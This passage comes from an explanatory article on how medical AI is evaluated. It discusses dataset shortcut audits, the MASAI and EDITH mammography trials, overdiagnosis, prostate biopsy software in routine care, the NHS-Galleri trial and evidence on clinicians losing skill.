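Such problems are common. McGenity and colleagues (2024) systematically reviewed 100 studies of AI that reads whole-slide images, for cancer and other diseases. They found that 99% had at least one area with a high or unclear risk of bias, or with concern about whether the study fitted the review's question. The 48 studies whose results they could combine had an average sensitivity of 96.3% and specificity of 93.3%. The review gives good reason to expect lower figures in practice, though it does not show that these are wrong. Even among products already on sale, only a minority have peer-reviewed external validation, according to Bani.

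"Unclear" often meant that a study had left out details needed to judge it, such as how the researchers had selected cases or separated training from test data. Reporting guidelines set out what researchers should report. STARD-AI (2025) is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, and TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for models that estimate the probability of a disease or outcome. Between them, they cover how researchers chose the cases, which reference standard they used and why, how they divided the data, whether they fixed the threshold in advance, and how they handled missing or uncertain results. TRIPOD+AI also covers how they assessed calibration.

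These guidelines cover what researchers report, not how they design a study, so a paper can follow them fully and still describe a weak test. They still help readers spot the weakness. Readers can see the problem with altered copies in the oral cancer study only because Paun and colleagues described how they assembled and divided their images.

### Searching for shortcuts before training

Developers can look for some of these faults before they train a network. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) presents G-AUDIT, a method that examines a dataset's recorded attributes, such as the hospital, the scanner or the patient's age. It scores each attribute on utility, which is how much the attribute reveals about the label, and detectability, which is how easily a model could recover the attribute from the image or other input. A network is most likely to use an attribute as a shortcut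 if both scores are high.

In the earlier example of two hospitals, half of all the slides show cancer, so without other information, a slide's label has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing whether the slide came from Hospital A, where 90% show cancer, or Hospital B, where 10% do, reduces this to 0.47 bits. The hospital's utility is the difference, 0.53 bits. Its detectability is probably also high, since de Jong and colleagues could identify a tile's hospital almost every time from some foundation models' feature vectors. By contrast, the day of the week of the biopsy might predict the label but leave no trace in the image, so the network could not use it.

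G-AUDIT plots every attribute's detectability against its utility, and developers can start with those that score high on both. They might then balance the data, or test the network separately within each hospital. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced an earlier version for medical images, checked the method against hundreds of trained models. The method reliably identified artefacts that biased the models but were nearly invisible to people. The researchers also applied it to a widely used collection of skin images.

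The method identifies possible shortcuts, but developers still have to test whether a trained network uses them. They also have to decide whether each attribute is really a shortcut. For example, microsatellite instability would score high on both measures in a dataset for predicting BRAF mutations, although it is a real property of the tumour.

A larger limitation is that G-AUDIT can examine only recorded information. In the oral cancer data, it could have flagged the collection an image came from, because about 90% of the images in one collection showed cancer, compared with about half in the other two. It could not have checked the microscope or staining used for the second collection, because its creators had not recorded them.

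## What clinical trials have shown

A test set is used to measure how often a network agrees with the reference diagnoses. The effect on patients also depends on where the threshold is set, whether a doctor acts on the network's result, and what further tests follow a positive result. Any of these can cancel the benefit that the network seemed to offer.

Suppose radiologists working alone find 75 of 100 breast cancers on mammograms. A network finds 80, including 15 that the radiologists miss, so together they could find 90. But the radiologists might dismiss 10 of those 15 as false alarms. They might also rely on the software and overlook 5 of the 10 cancers that only they would have found. They would then still find 75, even though the network's sensitivity was 80%.

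In the strongest design for a clinical trial, researchers randomly assign people to be examined with or without the software and then follow everyone, including those with negative results. A trial measures the outcome of the whole procedure, so its result applies only to the way the software was used. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes two Swedish studies that used AI differently. In one, software determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram. In the other, it served as a third reader alongside two radiologists, who could not see its results.

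### Early computer-aided mammography

The United States adopted an earlier kind of mammography software before anyone had tested the whole procedure on a large scale. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system in 1998. These systems marked suspicious spots for the radiologist to check, relying largely on hand-designed measurements of the image, sometimes combined with a small neural network. In tests on stored mammograms, they marked many cancers that radiologists had overlooked. Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, began paying extra for their use, and by 2008 radiologists were using them for about three-quarters of the screening mammograms it covered.

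Fenton, Taplin and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, studied 43 American facilities, seven of which had introduced computer-aided detection software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or about 300 more false alarms for every 10,000 women without cancer. Biopsies increased by about a fifth. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but the rise could easily have been due to chance.

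The radiologists in that study were new to the software and were reading film. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) examined more than 600,000 later digital mammograms in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms whether or not they used the software, and their sensitivity was 85.3% with it and 87.3% without it. Neither study was randomised, so differences between clinics may have hidden a small benefit, but a large one would probably have shown up in so many mammograms.

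### The MASAI trial

Modern networks have been tested more strictly, in a randomised trial. Some European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently. This doubles the work although nearly all the mammograms are normal, as Yao and Chae (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*. The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether software could safely replace most of the second readings. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard double reading. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

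The software, Transpara, is a convolutional network. It was trained on data from more than 200,000 examinations in ten countries, according to Cebu Daily News' *AI helps doctors spot breast cancer in scans*. In the trial, it gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists also used the software to help find suspicious areas. No woman received a result from the software alone.

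*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, puts the reduction in reading workload at 44%. If every mammogram in the control group was read twice, those in the AI group were read about 1.12 times on average, so roughly one in eight had a second reader. Hours of work may have fallen by less, because radiologists might take longer over a mammogram when they know no colleague will check it.

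An early safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists had found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052), according to the review *Augmentation or erosion*. The gap was wider in the complete trial:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
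| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome of the MASAI trial was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due. They matter because they include the cancers that screening missed, and many of them grow quickly. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that AI-supported reading was not much worse than reading without AI. The researchers decided in advance that the rate with AI could be at most 20% higher. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18. Since the upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20, AI-supported reading narrowly met the criterion.

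The same confidence interval includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The rates correspond to about 82 women with interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. If the two procedures were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) nevertheless reported that AI "achieved a 12 percent reduction in interval cancer rates". Stephen Duffy, an expert on cancer screening who had no part in the trial, told the news agency AFP that the reduction was not significant (Cebu Daily News).

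The figures for more dangerous interval cancers need the same caution. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the generally faster-growing types (those other than "luminal A"), and the control group had 59. These counts give a confidence interval for the ratio of about 0.49 to 1.08. Gommers and colleagues present this comparison only as a description of what they observed.

The evidence is better for sensitivity, where the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.031). Specificity did not fall, whereas it had with the older software. However, MASAI compared the software with reading by two radiologists. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so the trial cannot show how much the software would add there.

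The trial also tested only one version of the software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with the newer version 2.1 on stored mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one, while both gave it to about 45% of interval cancers. Updating the software would therefore change which women's mammograms have two readers under MASAI's rule. The change would probably be an improvement, but a screening programme would have to monitor the results to be sure.

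### Overdiagnosis

Sensitivity rose, but the fall in interval cancers was much smaller than the increase in cancers found at screening. The figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Even at the favourable end of the confidence interval, the reduction would be only about 33.

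Most of the extra cancers must therefore have been growing too slowly to be noticed before the next screen. That screen would have found some of them, so AI brought their diagnosis forward. Others might never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime, and diagnosing these is called overdiagnosis. Unlike a false alarm, an overdiagnosed tumour really is cancer. The woman may have surgery and radiotherapy that cannot benefit her, and nobody can tell that she was overdiagnosed.

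Sensitivity does not show which of these possibilities is correct. Here it is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those cancers and interval cancers, so each overdiagnosed cancer raises it. In the worst case, 65 of the 76 extra cancers were overdiagnosed (all except the 11 matched by fewer interval cancers). Excluding those 65 would lower the AI group's sensitivity from 80.5% to about 77%, and its advantage from nearly 7 percentage points to about 3.

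In its paper, the European Cancer Prevention Organization argues that the extra cancers point to a real benefit, because most were small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes. This addresses the worry that AI mainly finds ductal carcinoma in situ, much of which might never become invasive. Consistent with this, Gommers and colleagues found that sensitivity was higher for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones. But some small invasive cancers grow very slowly too, so the argument is suggestive at best.

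Duffy proposed following the women further to see whether the control group "catches up". If later screens find about 65 more cancers in the control group than in the AI group, then AI mostly found the extra cancers early. If the gap remains after many years, that would be evidence of overdiagnosis. Showing that earlier diagnosis prevented deaths would take even longer and probably require far more women.

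### The UK trial of about 700,000 women

In February 2025 the UK government announced a larger trial, called EDITH, with nearly 700,000 women at 30 screening sites. It will test whether one radiologist working with AI can safely do what two radiologists do now.

The main advantage of such a trial is its size. If half the women were randomly assigned to each way of reading and the rates of interval cancer were the same as in MASAI, the ratio would again be 0.88, but the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.78 to 0.99. That interval narrowly excludes 1, so the trial would show that AI reduces interval cancers. If the true ratio were close to 1, the trial could rule out all but a small increase, a much stronger assurance than MASAI's limit of 20%. It could also give usable results for smaller groups, such as women with very dense breasts, in whom cancers are harder to see.

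The NHS invites women for mammograms every three years, which gives missed cancers more time to appear between screenings than in Sweden. This should increase the number of interval cancers and make the comparison more precise, but researchers cannot finish counting them until three years after the last woman's mammogram. To measure overdiagnosis, they would have to follow both groups through later screening rounds.

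### Prostate biopsies in routine care

No completed randomised trial of a neural network for reading biopsy slides appears to have been published, but one has been published for cervical smears. Anttila, Pokhrel and colleagues (2011) followed about 500,000 Finnish women whose smears had been randomly assigned to conventional reading or to PAPNET, a neural-network system from the 1990s. The two groups later had about the same rate of cervical cancer.

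For biopsies, some of the most detailed evidence from routine care comes from ARTICULATE PRO, an observational study of the Paige Prostate software at three English teaching hospitals. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026) covers 1,613 cases, each consisting of one patient's biopsy samples. Pathologists used the software to report 1,049 of them. Unlike the version the FDA authorised, the version in this study also suggested a grade.

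The hospitals introduced the software in stages. Pathologists first worked without it to provide a baseline. Next, they recorded their diagnosis before looking at the software's result, and asked a second pathologist if the two differed by more than the study's rules allowed. In the last stage, they could consult the software at any time.

The middle stage shows most clearly how diagnoses changed. It covered 386 cases at two of the hospitals, because the third found the extra data entry too slow. Pathologists changed 21 reports (5.4%) after seeing the software's result. They changed the grade in 19. Of the other two, one went from benign to a low-grade cancer and one to "atypical small acinar proliferation" (suspicious but not conclusive). Specialists who met at each hospital judged that five of the changes (1.3% of cases) might have affected the patient's care. With so few, the 95% confidence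 interval is wide, from about 0.4% to 3%.

It is unclear how many of these changes the software caused, because the study's rules also triggered a second opinion in 142 of the 386 cases, and no group had second opinions without the software. In the low-grade cancer case, the pathologist had already noticed the tiny suspicious area and considered ordering an extra stain, but expected the software to flag it. The final grade matched the software's in only nine of the 19 cases where the grade changed. In two of the others, the software suggested raising the first pathologist's grade, but the second pathologist lowered it, and the final report used the lower grade. Software could still be useful if it sends the right cases to a colleague, even when its own grade is wrong.

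To measure the effect on routine work, Browning and colleagues compared the last stage with the first:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases with extra antibody stains, without software | 38.9% | 25.7% | 40.0% |
| Cases with extra antibody stains, with software | 24.1% | 14.0% | 20.7% |
| Adjusted change in average time to report | −30.1 hours | +6.4 hours | −28.9 hours |

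The fall in antibody stains was statistically significant at all three hospitals after adjustment for the mix of diagnoses. The change in reporting time was significant only at Hospital A, where the software was fully integrated with the laboratory's computer system. At Hospital B, two pathologists report every case in time for a scheduled meeting, which leaves less room for software to speed up reporting.

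The study compared earlier and later cases over about two years, so other changes at the hospitals may have contributed to the results. At Hospital C, some of the pathologists also changed. Using fewer stains saves money and time, but it benefits patients only if pathologists do not miss cancers that a stain would have revealed. The proportions of benign and cancerous diagnoses did not change significantly, so a large shift is unlikely. However, a few missed cancers among several hundred cases would not have noticeably changed those proportions, and the study did not follow the patients.

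The software's accuracy is also uncertain, because the reference standard was the final report, which pathologists had written after seeing the software's result. If the software and the pathologist both missed a cancer, the study counted the case as correctly cleared. During the middle stage, the software flagged 16 of 39 benign cases (41%) at Hospital A. Its specificity was 94% in the FDA's evidence, but that figure was for single slides, and a case in this study had about nine. If each benign slide has a 6% chance of a false alarm, about 43% of benign cases will have at least one. In the last stage, the software flagged only 7 of 67 benign cases (10%) at the same hospital. Browning and colleagues think the small number of benign cases in the middle stage probably explains most of the difference.

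All the pathologists were urology specialists, and generalists might benefit more from the software. Paige helped design the study and write the paper but took no part in the analysis. The paper suggests that using the software throughout the UK could improve 3,000 to 5,000 reports a year. About 900 to 1,300 of those changes might affect care, if such changes occur in 1.3% of all reports, as they did in the study.

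### The NHS-Galleri trial

A large randomised trial has tested Galleri, a blood test for cancer whose published versions do not use a neural network. The trial still shows how a test that is accurate in people with known cancer can fall short when researchers measure its effect on a population.

The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports that 142,942 people without symptoms had either the usual NHS screening or the same screening plus a yearly Galleri test. Participants were aged 50 to 77 and gave blood three times over two years, according to NHS-Galleri's own summary of the results. The main goal was to reduce the combined number of cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV. Stage III cancers are usually large or have spread nearby, while stage IV cancers have spread to distant parts of the body. The trial missed its goal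 because the combined number did not differ between the groups.

Stage IV diagnoses alone were 14% lower in the tested group over the whole trial, across 12 types of cancer that doctors often find late. The reduction grew from 9% in the first round of testing to 22% in the second and 26% in the third. That pattern is plausible, since the first test cannot prevent cancers that are already at stage IV. The tested group also had more stage III cancers, especially in the first round. If a test finds 100 cancers at stage III that would otherwise have been found at stage IV, the combined count stays the same, though those patients may have better prospects.

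This is a reasonable defence of the test, but the researchers had chosen the combined count as their main measure before they saw the results. When a trial misses its main goal, a good secondary result is weaker evidence, because the more outcomes a trial measures, the more likely it is that one will look favourable by chance. However, NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First results announced from trial of blood test for cancer* notes that the researchers had planned the stage IV analysis in advance, so it deserves more weight than an outcome picked afterwards.

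Overdiagnosis is an open question here too. The ASCO Post gives the total number of cancers in each group and the number found by screening, from which the rest follows:

| | With Galleri | Without Galleri |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening | 1,173 | 290 |
| Cancers found in other ways | 2,464 | 3,110 |
| All cancers | 3,637 | 3,400 |

Screening found 883 more cancers in the group that had Galleri than in the untested group, while doctors found 646 fewer in other ways, including fewer in emergencies. Overall, the Galleri group had 237 more cancers diagnosed. Without Galleri, some of these would probably have been found after the trial ended, and others might never have been found. The researchers plan to repeat the analysis of late-stage cancers with 12 more months of data. If many of the 237 were early diagnoses, the number of cancers found in the untested group should begin to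 catch up.

The researchers will also need to count deaths, because a fall in stage IV cancers does not guarantee that fewer people die. UKCTOCS, an earlier British trial with about 200,000 women, tested ovarian cancer screening using yearly blood tests, with ultrasound scans for women whose results were worrying. This screening lowered stage IV diagnoses by about a quarter but did not significantly reduce deaths from the disease.

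### Whether doctors lose skill

Trials that compare care with and without software do not measure how doctors perform without it after months of using it. The best evidence on this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. Neural networks can mark possible growths on the live video.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software but still performed some colonoscopies without it. They compared these colonoscopies with those done before the software was introduced. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), as HMP Global Learning Network reports. The researchers concluded that continuous exposure to AI might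 reduce unaided detection.

The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the software, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. Venet Osmani, a specialist in clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), urged caution for this reason. Workload is one possible explanation. The centres performed 795 colonoscopies in the three months before they introduced the software and 1,382 in the three months after, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully.

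A Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They recorded how often a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more:

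| | Before software | With software | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, their results were about the same as before they had it, once the analysis allowed for differences between individual doctors. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software was removed were 0.93 times the odds before they had it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). A small loss of skill is still possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate, a ratio of 0.69, looks unlikely for these six doctors. The results for the less experienced doctors are harder to interpret because these doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

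Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were switching between colonoscopies with and without the software, and may have grown used to its help. The Norwegian doctors no longer had it at all, and any dependence may have worn off. If so, the risk is greatest when the software fails at a hospital that normally uses it.

One pathologist in ARTICULATE PRO had already changed how they worked, expecting the software to settle whether a stain was needed, but the study did not measure how well pathologists read slides after losing access to the software. A hospital could measure this by having its pathologists report a random sample of biopsies without the software each month and comparing the results with those from before it introduced the software.
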